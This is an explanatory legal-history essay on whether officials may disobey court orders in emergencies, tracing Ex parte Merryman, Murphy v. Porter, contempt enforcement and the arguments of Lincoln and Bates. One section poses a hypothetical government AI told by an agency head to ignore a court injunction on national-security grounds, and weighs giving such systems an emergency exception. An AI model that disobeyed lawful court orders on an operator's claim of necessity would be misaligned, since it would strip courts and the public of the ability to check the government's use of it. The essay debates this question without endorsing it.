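# Wartime necessity and the duty to obey courts, from Ex parte Merryman to government AI

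## Court orders, habeas corpus and emergency power: what the argument is about

American constitutional law has long faced the question of whether an official may disobey a court in an emergency. In the simplest case, an official believes that obeying a judge will endanger the country. If she obeys and was right about the danger, people suffer for the sake of a legal formality. If she refuses, she has decided her own case, and the next official to refuse may have a worse reason or an invented one.

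The standard example comes from May 1861, early in the Civil War, when the US Army was holding a Maryland planter named John Merryman. Chief Justice Roger Taney ordered the general in charge to bring Merryman before him, and the general declined. Both defenders and critics of presidential power cite the case, and a fair amount of their disagreement is about a few legal terms that are easy to confuse.

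### Orders and opinions

A court order, or judgment, is a court's command in a particular case, and it binds the parties it names. An opinion is the court's written reasons. Most lawyers treat the two differently when the losing party is the president.

The theory behind the difference is called departmentalism. According to *Can Trump Defy the Supreme Court?*, in the newsletter Executive Functions, the theory holds that the president has his own power to interpret the laws because the Constitution tells him to see that they are faithfully executed. On the dominant version, he must still carry out the Supreme Court's judgment in a case he loses, but he need not adopt the Court's reasoning anywhere else. Some departmentalists would let him refuse the judgment too.

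Lincoln held something like the dominant version. In his first inaugural address, less than three months before Merryman's arrest, he granted that a Supreme Court decision binds the parties to the suit, but warned that if decisions in ordinary lawsuits fixed national policy for good, the people would "have ceased to be their own rulers" (quoted in Bomboy, 2023, *Lincoln and Taney's great writ showdown*).

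The distinction also changes what one can accuse Lincoln's officers of. As Ragsdale (2007) points out in *Ex parte Merryman and Debates on Civil Liberties During the Civil War*, Taney wrote an opinion that Merryman was entitled to go free but never ordered his release. The Army therefore ignored an order to produce the prisoner, which is serious, but not an order to free him.

Governments sometimes promise more than departmentalism requires. In 2025 the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before the Supreme Court, told the justices that the administration would respect the Court's opinions as well as its judgments. In *Remedies for a Constitutional Crisis*, Baude, Bray and Levy (2026) think this may be the broadest formal concession the executive branch has ever made to the Court.

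### Habeas corpus and the Suspension Clause

Taney issued a writ of habeas corpus (Latin for "you have the body"), an order to a jailer to bring a prisoner before a judge and justify the detention. If the justification fails, the judge orders the prisoner's release.

The writ of habeas corpus and the practice of suspending it both come from England. Amy Barrett, who has since joined the Supreme Court, and the law professor Neal Katyal give the history in *The Suspension Clause*, an essay for the National Constitution Center. Kings often ignored the writ, and Parliament passed the Habeas Corpus Act of 1679 to stop them. But Parliament also suspended the writ when it thought the king needed to lock up dangerous people quickly, and several American states did the same during the Revolutionary War.

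The US Constitution keeps both halves of this inheritance in one sentence of Article I: "The Privilege of the Writ of Habeas Corpus shall not be suspended ..." The writ can therefore be suspended only during a rebellion or invasion, and only if public safety requires it.

Suspension is a lawful, temporary withdrawal of the right to habeas corpus. While it lasts, the president can imprison people indefinitely without justifying the detention to a judge. In *Ex parte Milligan* (1866), however, the Supreme Court explained that a suspension removes the prisoner's privilege but not the writ itself. A judge may still issue the writ, the jailer may answer that a suspension covers the prisoner, and the judge then decides whether that answer is valid.

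The Suspension Clause does not specify who may suspend habeas corpus. The notes of the 1787 Constitutional Convention make this omission look odder. The Founders' Constitution, under *Article 1, Section 9, Clause 2*, reprints a proposal of 20 August that barred suspension "by the Legislature" except on the most urgent occasions and for a limited number of months. Eight days later Gouverneur Morris moved nearly the present wording, which mentioned neither the legislature nor a time limit. John Rutledge wanted no power to suspend. James Wilson doubted that anyone would ever need one, since judges could already keep a suspect in jail by refusing bail. The delegates accepted the ban without dissent and the exception by seven states to three. The notes do not explain why the legislature was left out. The omission can be read as leaving room for the president, or as Morris cutting words that everybody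 thought obvious.

Taney argued that the power to suspend habeas corpus belongs to Congress because the Suspension Clause sits in the article on Congress. Lincoln replied that the text did not specify which branch held the power, and that a provision written for emergencies could hardly require everyone to wait for Congress to assemble. Barrett and Katyal report that most authorities now side with Taney. They count four suspensions since ratification: the Civil War, eleven South Carolina counties during Reconstruction, two provinces of the Philippines in 1905, and Hawaii after Pearl Harbor. In every case except Lincoln's, Congress first gave the executive authority to suspend the writ.

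In May 2025 Stephen Miller, a deputy White House chief of staff, told reporters that the administration was "actively looking" at suspending habeas corpus to speed up deportations. *The Trump Administration Seriously Considered Unilaterally Suspending the Writ of Habeas Corpus* (Reason, 2026) describes a serious internal debate about doing so without Congress, which ended after a White House lawyer explained why the plan was legally dubious.

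The Constitution does not say who may suspend the privilege of habeas corpus. If a president can suspend it alone, an officer who keeps a prisoner under such a suspension has a lawful answer to the writ and disobeys no one by giving it. If only Congress can, the officer has no such answer, and he is in defiance if he keeps holding the prisoner after a judge rejects it. Defiance here means knowingly refusing to carry out a binding court order.

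### How a court makes the government obey

Noncompliance is any failure to carry out a court order. It includes delay, evasion and carelessness, as well as open defiance, which is the extreme case. A court's main tool against noncompliance is contempt, the offence of disobeying a court, which a judge can punish with fines or arrest. Contempt has weaknesses at nearly every stage when used against the federal government.

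A judge may declare a policy unlawful, or set it aside, without exposing anyone to contempt, as the Congressional Research Service explains to members of Congress in *Enforcement of Court Orders Against the Executive Branch* (2025). Contempt is possible only after an injunction, which orders an agency or official to do or stop doing something specific. If officials carry on with a policy after a judge has set it aside, the judge can issue an injunction. In several cases in 2025, the plaintiffs filed a motion to enforce after the injunction, and the judge repeated the command, which carries no penalty either.

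Courts can then turn to two kinds of contempt. Civil contempt is meant to force compliance, so a judge can fine or jail an official until he complies. Criminal contempt punishes a past refusal and needs a prosecutor. The federal rules generally require the judge to ask the government's lawyers to prosecute, and to appoint an outside lawyer if they decline. Some judges and scholars doubt that such appointments are constitutional. The president can pardon criminal contempt but not civil contempt.

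The job of making the arrest then falls to the US marshals. The U.S. Code's *Title 28—Judiciary and Judicial Procedure* makes the Marshals Service a bureau of the Justice Department "under the authority and direction of the Attorney General", and the president appoints the marshal for each district and can remove him. It also makes protecting the federal courts and enforcing their orders the service's "primary role and mission". It has no obvious rule for what a marshal should do if a judge orders an arrest and the Attorney General forbids it. According to the Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the federal courts, marshals worked relatively free of executive oversight until they came under the Attorney General in 1861, the year of Merryman's arrest.

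Courts may be able to enforce their orders even if a marshal is disloyal. Noll's *Civil Contempt Against a Defiant Executive* (2025) argues that judges can impose noncustodial penalties and appoint their own deputies. An older option is the posse comitatus, in which courts summon ordinary citizens to enforce the law. Lincoln's Attorney General, Edward Bates, described it in 1861 as a right of the courts as old as the common law. Baude and colleagues are unsure whether federal courts still have that power or what using it would mean today, and they would not want a judge to depend on it.

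Given all this, it is a little surprising that court orders mostly work. Parrillo, in *The Endgame of Administrative Law* (2018), surveyed contempt proceedings against federal agencies and found that judges sometimes held agencies and officials in contempt but rarely fined or jailed anyone, and that when they tried, appeal courts often stopped them. He also noted that presidents had not told the marshals to leave contempt orders unenforced. Findings of contempt seemed to have an effect even without penalties, which Parrillo attributes to a norm of compliance among officials and the shame of breaking it. A small piece of later evidence also points to this norm. In July 2025 a Justice Department official insisted that the administration had "always complied with all court orders". Baude and colleagues call this a gross overstatement, but they also read it as an admission that open defiance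 is improper.

If officials obey courts mainly to avoid shame, a respectable excuse for disobedience could do more harm than any shortage of marshals, and necessity is the most respectable excuse.

### Three claims that people run together

An official who does not want to obey a court order can be making any of three claims, and they have very different consequences.

One argument for disobeying a court order is that the order has no legal force. Bates made this claim in 1861, when he advised that officers could refuse a writ of habeas corpus because the courts had no jurisdiction, meaning no legal authority, over the president's action. In principle everyone accepts some version of the claim, but they disagree about how far it extends. Baude (2008), in *The Judgment Power*, imagines a federal trial court in California trying to preside over a president's impeachment trial, and says that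 its judgment would bind nobody. He limits the claim to judgments that a court had no jurisdiction to issue. Paulsen (1993), in *The Merryman Power*, concedes that nearly everyone expects presidents to enforce specific judgments, but argues that a president may refuse to enforce a judgment the president believes to be legally mistaken, even if the court had jurisdiction.

Another claim is that the order is wrong but binding. President Truman took this position in 1952, when the Supreme Court ruled against his seizure of the steel mills during the Korean War. He denounced the decision in private but obeyed it. This is the ordinary position of anyone who loses in court. A federal judge in Washington put the rule strongly in 2025, saying that a party must obey an order "no matter how erroneous it may be" until a court reverses it. The Supreme Court had by then thrown out the order in his case,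 but he applied the rule because officials had broken the order while it was still in force.

Someone who thinks an order is wrong can still ask for a stay, a court decision that puts the order on hold, usually during an appeal. Courts can grant stays quickly. On 25 February 2025 a district judge told the government to pay certain foreign-aid money by 11:59 p.m. the next day. Chief Justice John Roberts put the order on hold shortly before the deadline, and a week later the full Supreme Court declined to block it further.

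The last claim is that the order is binding but necessity overrides it. General William Harney, answering a writ of habeas corpus in Missouri a few days before Merryman's arrest, wrote that the crisis there compelled him to observe a "higher law". He also told the judge that the prisoner was no longer in his custody, which, if true, was a complete answer by itself. Lincoln similarly maintained in his message to Congress that July that he had broken no law, but also argued that breaking one would have been right if it saved the government.

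Lawyers naturally argue both that an order was void and that necessity justified disobeying it, but this makes the precedent hard to interpret, because an official who wins on the first claim has shown nothing about the second. Another court can decide whether the first court had jurisdiction, since that is a question of law, but whether an emergency was grave enough to justify disobedience depends on facts that the official usually controls and that nobody can check at the time.

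The dispute about necessity is between two rules. A necessity exception would allow an official to disobey a court order when obeying it would cause grave public harm. An exceptionless duty would require officials to obey court orders regardless of any emergency they claim, though a court could still change or stay its own order. Baude's jurisdictional limit is compatible with an exceptionless duty, since nobody ever had a duty to obey a void order.

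### Why the question now arises for AI

The same choice now arises for government AI, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks for a public body, such as detention, policing, payments and military work. Suppose such a system had been running the foreign-aid payments in February 2025. It would have received an injunction with a deadline of 11:59 p.m., and perhaps a message from the head of the agency telling it to hold the money because national security required it. A human clerk could stall, call a lawyer or resign, and would decide that evening. What the system does depends largely on choices its developers and the agency made months earlier, and those choices may govern thousands of cases at once. Somebody therefore has to decide in advance which instruction it should follow. One proposal is law-following AI, agents designed to refuse illegal instructions and illegal methods even when the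 people they work for want them. The proposal leaves open what such an agent should do when those people say there is an emergency.

The main positions, on officials and then on machines, are these:

- Necessity can override a court, because a government that lets itself be destroyed can enforce no law at all.
- A court's judgment binds the executive even in an emergency, so long as the court had jurisdiction.
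- Exceptions are sometimes justified, but someone other than the official who wants one has to grant it, such as a higher court that issues a stay or a Congress that suspends habeas corpus.
- Government AI should obey every court order, whatever its operators tell it about an emergency.
- Government AI should have an emergency exception, if anyone can write one that stays narrow.

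## What happened in Ex parte Merryman

In the second half of April 1861 the US government had trouble getting soldiers to its capital. Virginia voted to secede on 17 April, and after that troops from the North could reach Washington only through Maryland, a slave state that might also secede. On 19 April a mob in Baltimore attacked a Massachusetts regiment that was changing trains there. Within a few days a party of militiamen and Baltimore policemen had destroyed six railway bridges outside the city and cut telegraph lines. No new troops reached Washington until 25 April.

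Lincoln had called Congress back into session, but not until 4 July. On 27 April he authorized Winfield Scott, the commanding general of the Army, to suspend the writ of habeas corpus where resistance on or near the military line between Philadelphia and Washington made it necessary for public safety. The officer in command on the spot could also suspend it. The law professor Stephen Vladeck prints the order in *Lincoln, Taney, and Ex parte Merryman* and adds that it did not become public for several months. Judges in Maryland therefore did not know that officers there had this power.

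### The arrest

John Merryman bred cattle on a large farm at Cockeysville, north of Baltimore. He had been president of the county commission and was an officer in a militia company, the Baltimore County Horse Guards. The Army suspected him of helping to destroy the bridges. At about two in the morning on 25 May, soldiers woke him, arrested him and took him to Fort McHenry in Baltimore. William Keim, a general in Pennsylvania, had ordered the arrest. George Cadwalader, who commanded the military district that included the fort, said he had known nothing about it until Merryman arrived.

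Merryman saw a lawyer within hours. Cadwalader would not let the lawyer read or copy the papers under which he was holding Merryman, so the petition for habeas corpus relied largely on what Merryman knew. Merryman believed the soldiers had come for the captain of a militia company, and said he was not its captain.

His lawyers took the petition to Chief Justice Taney at his home in Washington. Taney, an 84-year-old Marylander, had written the *Dred Scott* decision of 1857, which denied that Black Americans could be citizens. Few people in the North thought him impartial, and they had some reason. *Ex parte Merryman Revisited*, by the attorney Alex Kleinman, quotes a letter Taney wrote that June, saying he preferred a "peaceful separation" of the states to military government. Taney went to Baltimore to hear the case, explaining that a hearing there would not take Cadwalader outside the limits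 of his command.

### What the court papers commanded

Most of the later argument depends on the exact wording of a few documents, which *Ex parte Merryman* (Circuit Court, D. Maryland) prints in full.

Taney's writ of habeas corpus, dated 26 May, ordered Cadwalader to appear at eleven the next morning, to have with him "the body of John Merryman", to state the date and cause of the detention, and to submit to whatever Taney decided in the matter. The marshal served it late on the afternoon of the 26th, a Sunday.

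Cadwalader did not appear on 27 May. He sent an aide, Colonel Lee, with a written reply. Cadwalader wrote that Merryman was accused of treason and belonged to an armed company hostile to the government. He added that the president had authorised him to suspend the writ in such cases and had instructed him that any errors should be "on the side of the safety of the country". He asked Taney to postpone the case until he could get instructions from the president. When Taney asked whether Lee had brought Merryman, Lee answered that his only instructions were to deliver the reply.

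Taney refused to wait and ordered an attachment, which directed the marshal to seize Cadwalader and bring him to court by noon on 28 May to answer for contempt. The only contempt it named was his refusal to produce Merryman. The marshal, Washington Bonifant, went to the fort that morning and sent in his name at the outer gate. He reported to the court that a messenger came back and told him "there was no answer to my card", and that he "was not permitted to enter the gate."

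Taney told a packed courtroom that the marshal had the power to summon a posse of citizens and seize the general, but he excused the marshal from trying because the Army was obviously stronger. According to Ragsdale, a prominent Baltimore lawyer named Andrew Ridgely offered to raise the posse anyway. Taney then ruled from the bench that the president could not suspend the privilege of habeas corpus, that soldiers who arrested a civilian had to hand him over to the civil authorities, and that Merryman was "entitled to be set at liberty". He filed a written opinion on 1 June according to most accounts, but Vladeck dates it to 17 June.

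The opinion ends with Taney's last order in the case. It commanded only the clerk, directing him to file the papers and send a sealed copy to Lincoln, who would then "determine what measures he will take" to make people respect the court's process.

### From the fort to the dropped case

Merryman stayed in Fort McHenry for about seven weeks, where family and friends visited him. On 10 July a federal grand jury indicted him for treason, accusing him of conspiring with some 500 others to make war on the United States by destroying the bridges and a telegraph line. The Army handed him to the civil authorities, and he went home after supporters posted bail of $40,000. One account dates his release to about 13 July, while Vladeck dates his return home to the 25th.

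Taney had written that the Army should have taken its evidence to the civil authorities, since the district attorney, the district judge and the marshal all lived within a few miles of Merryman's house. Once the civil authorities had the case, Taney himself delayed it. He postponed every treason case in Maryland from November 1861 to the following April, was then too ill to sit in 1862, and told the district judge not to hear such cases without him because treason carried the death penalty. The Maryland State Archives' biography *John Merryman (1824-1881)* quotes the historian Jonathan White's explanation that Taney sympathised with the defendants and also thought a fair trial was impossible under martial law.

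Taney was one obstacle to a trial, and prosecutors also doubted that a Maryland jury would convict. In July 1863 they replaced the first indictment with a more careful one that named each bridge and cut the number of accomplices to 100. The case still had not come to trial when Taney died in October 1864, or when the war ended. The new US attorney for Maryland, Andrew Ridgely, dropped it on 23 April 1867. He had offered to raise the posse six years earlier.

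Merryman sued Cadwalader for $50,000 in a state court in February 1863, and the county sheriff seized some of the general's property. Two weeks later Congress passed an act that shielded officers from such suits and moved the suits to federal courts. Merryman gave up his case in 1864, and a second suit lapsed in April 1865. No court ever tried Merryman for what the Army said he had done, or decided whether Cadwalader owed him anything for detaining him.

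### The usual account and Tillman's challenge

In the usual account, Taney ordered the Army to free Merryman and Lincoln refused. Amy Barrett gave this account in 2008, writing that Taney had "ordered Merryman freed." The law professor John Yoo wrote that the case was probably "the only unambiguous example" of a president refusing to obey a federal court. In a 2022 lecture, Justice Sonia Sotomayor listed it as one of only two times presidents had ignored Supreme Court rulings. Michael Stokes Paulsen built a theory of presidential power on the case and named the power after it.

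All these quotations come from the footnotes of Seth Barrett Tillman's *Ex Parte Merryman* (2015), which collects dozens of versions of the usual account from judges, historians and law professors and checks them against the court papers. Tillman thinks the quoted accounts are wrong, and his main finding is hard to dispute. Taney said that Merryman was entitled to go free but ordered nobody to free him, so Lincoln cannot have defied an order to release him. Others, including Ragsdale, had noticed this earlier, with little effect on the law reviews.

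Tillman also argues that even a release order would not have bound Lincoln. Cadwalader was the only defendant. Lincoln was not served with any papers and had no chance to be heard before the hearings ended on 28 May, so he was not a party whom an order would bind. Taney's opinion, unlike his orders, did not require anyone to do anything. Tillman points out that Lincoln probably could not have appealed, though critics often say he should have. The Supreme Court had held in 1847 that it could not review decisions a justice made in chambers, meaning on his own and outside a regular session of the Court. Even if Taney was sitting as a circuit judge, only a losing party can appeal, and because Taney had ordered no relief, Merryman was formally the losing party.

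Tillman also defends General Cadwalader. Jailers rarely attend habeas hearings in person, and Cadwalader sent an officer with a written answer. He had about 17 hours, overnight, to find a lawyer and answer a hard constitutional question during a civil war. His reply was courteous and asked for more time. The marshal did not report who kept him out of the fort, and his report does not establish that Cadwalader was there. Tillman thinks the fort had its own commander, a Major Morris.

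Replies to Tillman have been rather thin. In *Merryman Redux*, a response to Yoo, Tillman (2019) complained that Yoo kept accusing Lincoln of "blatant defiance" without saying which order he meant. About the only answer to the point that Lincoln was not a party to the suit is Paulsen's 2004 suggestion that the executive and the military were "in effect parties to the case". Richard Fallon, another law professor, used to write that Lincoln defied an order to release a prisoner, but by 2018 he was writing that Lincoln "supported Union military officers in defying a writ of habeas corpus". Tillman lists the 2018 statement among those that had not taken his work into account, but it is a different and much more careful claim than Fallon's earlier one.

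### How much of the challenge survives

Cadwalader did disobey the writ, which ordered him to bring Merryman to court. Tillman conceded this in 2019, but compared it to what people normally do when a judge issues a temporary order without hearing them first.

Cadwalader's request for more time does little to excuse his failure to produce Merryman. Seventeen hours was very little time to prepare a constitutional defence, but it was enough to bring a man from Fort McHenry to a courtroom in the same city. Cadwalader could have produced Merryman, claimed that habeas corpus was suspended, and asked for a week to argue the point while keeping him in custody. Tillman notes that modern federal rules give a government officer 60 days to answer an ordinary lawsuit. Habeas corpus exists because governments used delay to keep people in prison, so the comparison does not help much. The order to produce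 Merryman also remained in force after Taney refused to postpone the hearing.

Tillman also argues that nobody could have obeyed the first two orders by 30 May, the date of the first documented report of the case to Lincoln. The writ required Merryman's appearance at eleven on 27 May, and the attachment required Cadwalader's at noon on the 28th, and both times had passed. Tillman reads the two orders correctly, but his argument would let any official escape an order with a deadline by waiting until the deadline passed. Courts can punish past refusals as criminal contempt, and Taney said on 28 May that Cadwalader would be liable to a fine and imprisonment if he were brought before the court.

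The writ also contained the clause requiring Cadwalader to submit to whatever Taney decided. This was probably standard wording, and it is hard to read it as an order to release Merryman once Taney had found him entitled to go free. Still, it weakens the claim that the writ required only Merryman's attendance.

Whether the writ was binding depends on whether Taney had jurisdiction, which is unclear. He began the hearing beside the district judge, as he would have in the circuit court, but then announced that he was acting as chief justice and that the district judge had been there only to advise. He seems to have wanted the prestige of the Supreme Court, although it had no jurisdiction over the case. Tillman (2024), in *What Court (if any) Decided Ex parte Merryman?*, shows that judges and scholars still disagree about which court decided the case, and that several have taken inconsistent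 positions.

A justice acting alone may have had no power to issue the writ, as the historian Mark Neely has argued, in which case Cadwalader did not disobey a valid order. But the Judiciary Act of 1789 explicitly gave individual justices that power, and Taney's successor, Salmon Chase, thought a justice could use it for prisoners within his own circuit, which for Taney included Maryland. Cadwalader did not raise the point in his reply, which relied entirely on the suspension. His brother, a federal judge in Philadelphia, privately agreed with Taney that only Congress could suspend habeas corpus, and thought Cadwalader should have said that he was holding Merryman as a prisoner of war.

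The evidence about Lincoln's part is much thinner. Cadwalader's family papers, now at the Historical Society of Pennsylvania, include a 27 May letter to him from E. D. Townsend, a staff officer at Army headquarters in Washington. Townsend acknowledged a report on Merryman's arrest, with four enclosures, that Cadwalader had sent by special messenger that same day. Headquarters therefore knew about the dispute a day before the marshal went to the fort. Tillman's closing pages, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *Did President Lincoln defy a court order by Chief Justice Taney?* reprints, refer to an order from Townsend. No surviving record shows whether that order had reached Cadwalader when the marshal came to the gate, or whether Cadwalader was the one who turned him away. Tillman says he would not be surprised if a document turned up proving either answer, or one in which Lincoln approved or disavowed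 disobeying courts.

Lincoln's first recorded contact with the case came on 30 May, when the US attorney for Maryland consulted him about it, though he may have read about it in the newspapers on the 27th. From then on he knew that a general was holding a man whom the chief justice had declared entitled to go free, and the Army held that man for another six weeks. In July Lincoln defended the suspension to Congress. The next day Attorney General Bates answered a formal question about whether the president could refuse a writ ordering "him or his agent" to produce a prisoner, and advised that he could. Tillman cites Bates's opinion to show that the government saw no need to defend itself over a release order, but in it Bates also defended exactly what Cadwalader had done, which was to refuse to produce a prisoner.

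If Taney had jurisdiction, the general defied the writ on 27 May, since he knew what it required. On the surviving evidence, Lincoln did not defy it that day, although he later adopted the general's refusal as his own policy. Paulsen describes the executive as in effect a party to the case. That is inaccurate as civil procedure, since Taney gave Lincoln no notice, but it fairly describes how the administration behaved afterwards.

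### The deputy marshal's return in Murphy v. Porter

Tillman suggests that real defiance by the Army might have included, for example, arresting Merryman's lawyer or seizing the chief justice on his way to court. Nothing like that happened in Baltimore, but something quite close to it happened in Washington five months later, in a rarely cited case.

John Murphy wanted his son James, who had enlisted in a New York regiment at about 17 without his father's consent, out of the Army. On 19 October 1861 Judge William Merrick of the federal circuit court in Washington issued a writ of habeas corpus to General Andrew Porter, the provost marshal, who ran the military police. Merrick's account of what followed appears in *United States ex rel. Murphy v. Porter*. The family's lawyer served the writ himself because the deputy marshal was busy. Porter told the lawyer that he was under arrest but could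 go about his business for the moment. The following Monday, soldiers put the lawyer in the guardhouse. When Merrick came home that evening he found an armed sentry at his door, and he did not go to court the next day.

The two remaining judges, James Dunlop and James Morsell, had Merrick's letter read into the record. They then ordered Porter to show cause by 26 October why they should not hold him in contempt, and gave the order to George Philips, a deputy marshal, to serve. On the 26th Philips swore in open court that he had not served it, because Lincoln had ordered him not to and had told him to report that the president had suspended the privilege of habeas corpus for soldiers in the District. Philips added that he intended no disrespect to the court.

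Dunlop gave the court's answer on 30 October. He said the case was "without a parallel in the judicial history of the United States". Nobody had told the courts of any suspension before Philips did, and a suspension could hardly apply retroactively to a writ that a judge had already issued. The court could have proceeded against Philips but thought it pointless, because he was powerless against the military. Dunlop held the president responsible, saying "The issue ought to be and is with the president." The court had no physical means of enforcing its process against the president's prohibition, and it declined to issue further process. Morsell added a protest that the law in America "knows no superior".

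This is better evidence against Lincoln than anything in the Merryman papers, because the instruction came before the court's order had reached the man it was meant for, and a deputy swore to the instruction in open court. But the evidence is still one deputy's statement. Lincoln gave the court no account of his own. The judges expressly assumed that the statement was true, reasoning that the president had known the facts and had not denied them.

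The order that Lincoln blocked was also a preliminary one, a summons to explain. Because nobody served it, Porter never had the chance to disobey it, and because the proceedings stopped there, no judge decided whether James Murphy should go home. (He had apparently left the guardhouse by then, and his family had asked Merrick whether they could treat him as free.) Lincoln's order to Philips kept the case from reaching a judgment, so the president never refused to carry one out. That may be the more troubling precedent, since it requires no open refusal, only a deputy marshal who obeys the president. It also shows how little the marshals' duty to the courts constrained them when the president gave them a contrary order.

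### Citing 1861

Neither Merryman nor Murphy is a precedent for a president refusing to obey a final judgment, because neither court entered one against the government. Merryman shows only that a general refused an order to produce a prisoner and that the president afterwards defended such refusals. In Murphy, according to one officer's sworn statement, the president stopped a federal court's process from being served on a subordinate.

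Both cases are also poor authority for a necessity exception, because neither officer who answered the court relied on one. Cadwalader and Philips each reported that the president had suspended habeas corpus, and so claimed to be acting lawfully. Even if Lincoln had the power to suspend it, the suspension gave Cadwalader a reason to hold Merryman but no obvious reason to keep him from the hearing.

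Nobody tested the claim of emergency either. In its favor, the bridges Merryman was accused of burning had carried the capital's reinforcements, and Taney would plainly have released him. Against it, Union troops had occupied Baltimore since 13 May, and Unionists won all six of Maryland's seats in a special congressional election on 13 June. By late July the government was content to have Merryman at home on bail. It is hard to see what harm would have come from bringing him across town under guard on 27 May, which was all the general had to do that morning.

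Later in 1861, Samuel Betts, a federal judge in New York, said he would follow Merryman, which he took to mean doing nothing about the writ before him. In 1863 the chief justice of Wisconsin thought a general's excuse for holding a prisoner was inadequate, but he withheld the attachment to avoid a conflict with the Army, citing the precedent other judges had set.

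## The argument that necessity can override a court

The judges who gave way to the Army after 1861 mostly did so out of prudence, which is weak evidence that the Army was right. The arguments that it was right come from two documents that the Lincoln administration produced on consecutive days in July 1861, and from legal scholars who built on them more than a century later. Lincoln argued from necessity, while his attorney general, Edward Bates, argued mostly that a president does not answer to judges for this kind of act. Later writers often merge the two arguments, but Lincoln's would excuse a president only while the country was in danger, and Bates's is much harder to confine to emergencies, although he tried to do so.

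### Lincoln's message of 4 July 1861

Lincoln made both of his arguments about habeas corpus in one dense paragraph of his *July 4th Message to Congress*, beginning with necessity, which he argued through a series of questions. Critics had complained that a man sworn to see the laws faithfully executed should not break them himself. Lincoln answered that people in nearly a third of the states were resisting all the laws, and the government could execute none of them there. He asked whether he had to let them all fail to avoid violating a single law "to a very limited extent". He described that law as so protective of liberty that in practice it freed more guilty people than innocent ones. He then argued that he would break his oath if he obeyed the law and the government fell as a result, when he believed that disregarding it would help save the government.

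The argument from necessity is better than an ordinary appeal to consequences because the law that the president declines to break will not survive if the government that enforces it falls. In Lincoln's framing, a president who obeys the law scrupulously loses both the law and the country.

Lincoln then said that the question had not really come up, because the administration did not believe it had violated any law. He rested his case on the reading that a president can suspend habeas corpus without Congress in a rebellion. If that reading is right, he did not need the necessity argument. He was more candid about his calls for volunteers and his enlargement of the regular Army. Those measures, "whether strictly legal or not", had met a public necessity, and he trusted Congress to ratify them.

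Lincoln claimed that suspension could not wait for Congress, but the timing of his July order weakens that claim. On 2 July, two days before Congress met, he signed *Authorizing General Winfield Scott To Suspend the Writ of Habeas Corpus*, which covered any military line between Washington and New York. His April order had stopped at Philadelphia. Even if the danger could not wait for Congress in April, it could presumably have waited two days in July. Lincoln's defenders can reply that Congress was free to stop him from 4 July onward and did not, though it also did not explicitly authorize suspension until March 1863.

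### From breaking a law to disobeying a court

Lincoln did not mention Taney, Merryman or a court order in the message. He asked whether a president may violate a law, which leaves open whether a president may disobey a judge who has applied the law to a particular prisoner. Paulsen (1993), in *The Merryman Power and the Dilemma of Autonomous Executive Branch Interpretation*, concedes that Lincoln claimed such a power only by implication, but argues that the same reasoning covers court orders. If the government will go to pieces unless the president suspends habeas corpus, it will also go to pieces if he obeys a court that tells him not to suspend it.

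The step seems right as far as the harm goes. Paulsen also asks what Lincoln should have done if Taney had ruled that secession was lawful and ordered him to stop fighting the war. Few people now would want Lincoln to have obeyed. Anyone who thinks he should have refused accepts that some court orders are too dangerous to carry out, unless they can show that such an order would have been void for some other reason.

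Lincoln's reasoning justifies disobeying a court order only if obeying it would endanger the government, and real orders usually require much less than that. The writ that General Cadwalader refused told him to bring one prisoner, Merryman, across Baltimore to court. A defender of Lincoln can answer that the danger lay in what would have followed. Chief Justice Taney would have freed Merryman, the other prisoners in Fort McHenry would have asked for the same, and men suspected of burning bridges would have been back beside the railway, with Maryland juries unlikely to convict them. This is a fair argument against releasing prisoners, but not against producing one in court. It is also hard to reconcile with Lincoln's own view that a ruling binds only the parties to the case, which would have let him give up Merryman and make the government's argument again for each of the others.

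Paulsen doubts that an appeal to the Supreme Court would have helped Lincoln. Only six justices were sitting in the spring of 1861. Five had been in the *Dred Scott* majority, and the sixth, Nathan Clifford, was a northern Democrat who supported that decision. Paulsen's guess about how they would have voted holds up fairly well. When the Court upheld Lincoln's blockade of southern ports in 1863, four of those six voted against him, and he won five to four with the help of three justices he had appointed. But many litigants expect to lose on appeal. If a hostile bench excused disobedience, a president could disobey whenever his opponents had appointed the judges.

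### Bates on the president as sole judge

Lincoln told Congress to expect a longer argument from his attorney general, Edward Bates. Bates dated his opinion the next day, and newspapers reprinted it. Lincoln had asked him whether the president, in a dangerous insurrection, could arrest and hold people he had probable cause to suspect of complicity with the insurgents. He had also asked whether, if so, the president could refuse to obey a writ of habeas corpus for them. Bates answered yes to both.

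He started from the separation of powers. The founders feared concentrated power, so they set up three equal departments with no arbiter over them. Any department that could set the limits of all three would in effect be sovereign. The three departments could therefore answer the same legal question differently, and none had the authority to reverse another's answer.

Bates next argued from the oath of office. In *Opinion on the Suspension of the Privilege of the Writ of Habeas Corpus*, he observes that other officers swear only to "support" the Constitution, while the president swears to "preserve, protect, and defend" it. He inferred that the president must put down an insurrection. Acts of Congress from 1795 and 1807 gave the president the militia, the Army and the Navy to do this, on the premise that courts and marshals were too weak. No statute said how to use these forces, so in Bates's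 view the president could meet an army with an army, close the ports, or lock up spies until the danger had passed. Bates concluded that the president had to be "the sole judge" of both the emergency and the means.

Bates therefore concluded that a judge could not use the writ to command a coequal president to submit to him. Addressing the writ to a general would not help, since a president acts through subordinates and their acts are his. Bates compared a habeas hearing to an appeal from the jailer's decision, and he thought nobody could seriously claim that a judge sitting alone might hear an appeal from the president on a political matter. He also thought the president did not need to suspend habeas corpus before arresting insurgents, any more than he needed to suspend replevin, the lawsuit by which owners recover seized goods, before taking weapons on their way to the enemy.

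Bates also quoted Taney against himself. In *Luther v. Borden* (1849), which arose from a struggle between two rival governments in Rhode Island, Taney had written for the Supreme Court that judges could not review a president's decision to call out the militia. If they could, they would have to free the people his troops had arrested, and the Constitution's promise of protection against insurrection would be "a guarantee of anarchy". This is a good debating point against Taney. But in *Luther* the Court itself decided that the question was not one for judges, so the case is a weak precedent for a president's refusal to obey a judge who has decided the opposite.

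The most obvious objection to Bates's argument is that the person who claims the emergency also decides whether there is one. Bates anticipated this, writing that all power is open to abuse, and that if presidents may be ambitious, legislatures may be factious and courts corrupt. He argued that the law does not presume that anyone is guilty of such crimes, and that it provides impeachment for whoever commits them.

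The reply leaves out an important difference between a judge and a jailer. A judge who wrongly frees a prisoner gains nothing from the error, and the government can often appeal or arrest the man again on better evidence. Under Bates's rule, the only way to correct a president who wrongly holds a prisoner would be impeachment, and the Senate has never convicted a president. Congress was not in session when the Army arrested Merryman, so even impeachment was unavailable on the day the general refused the writ.

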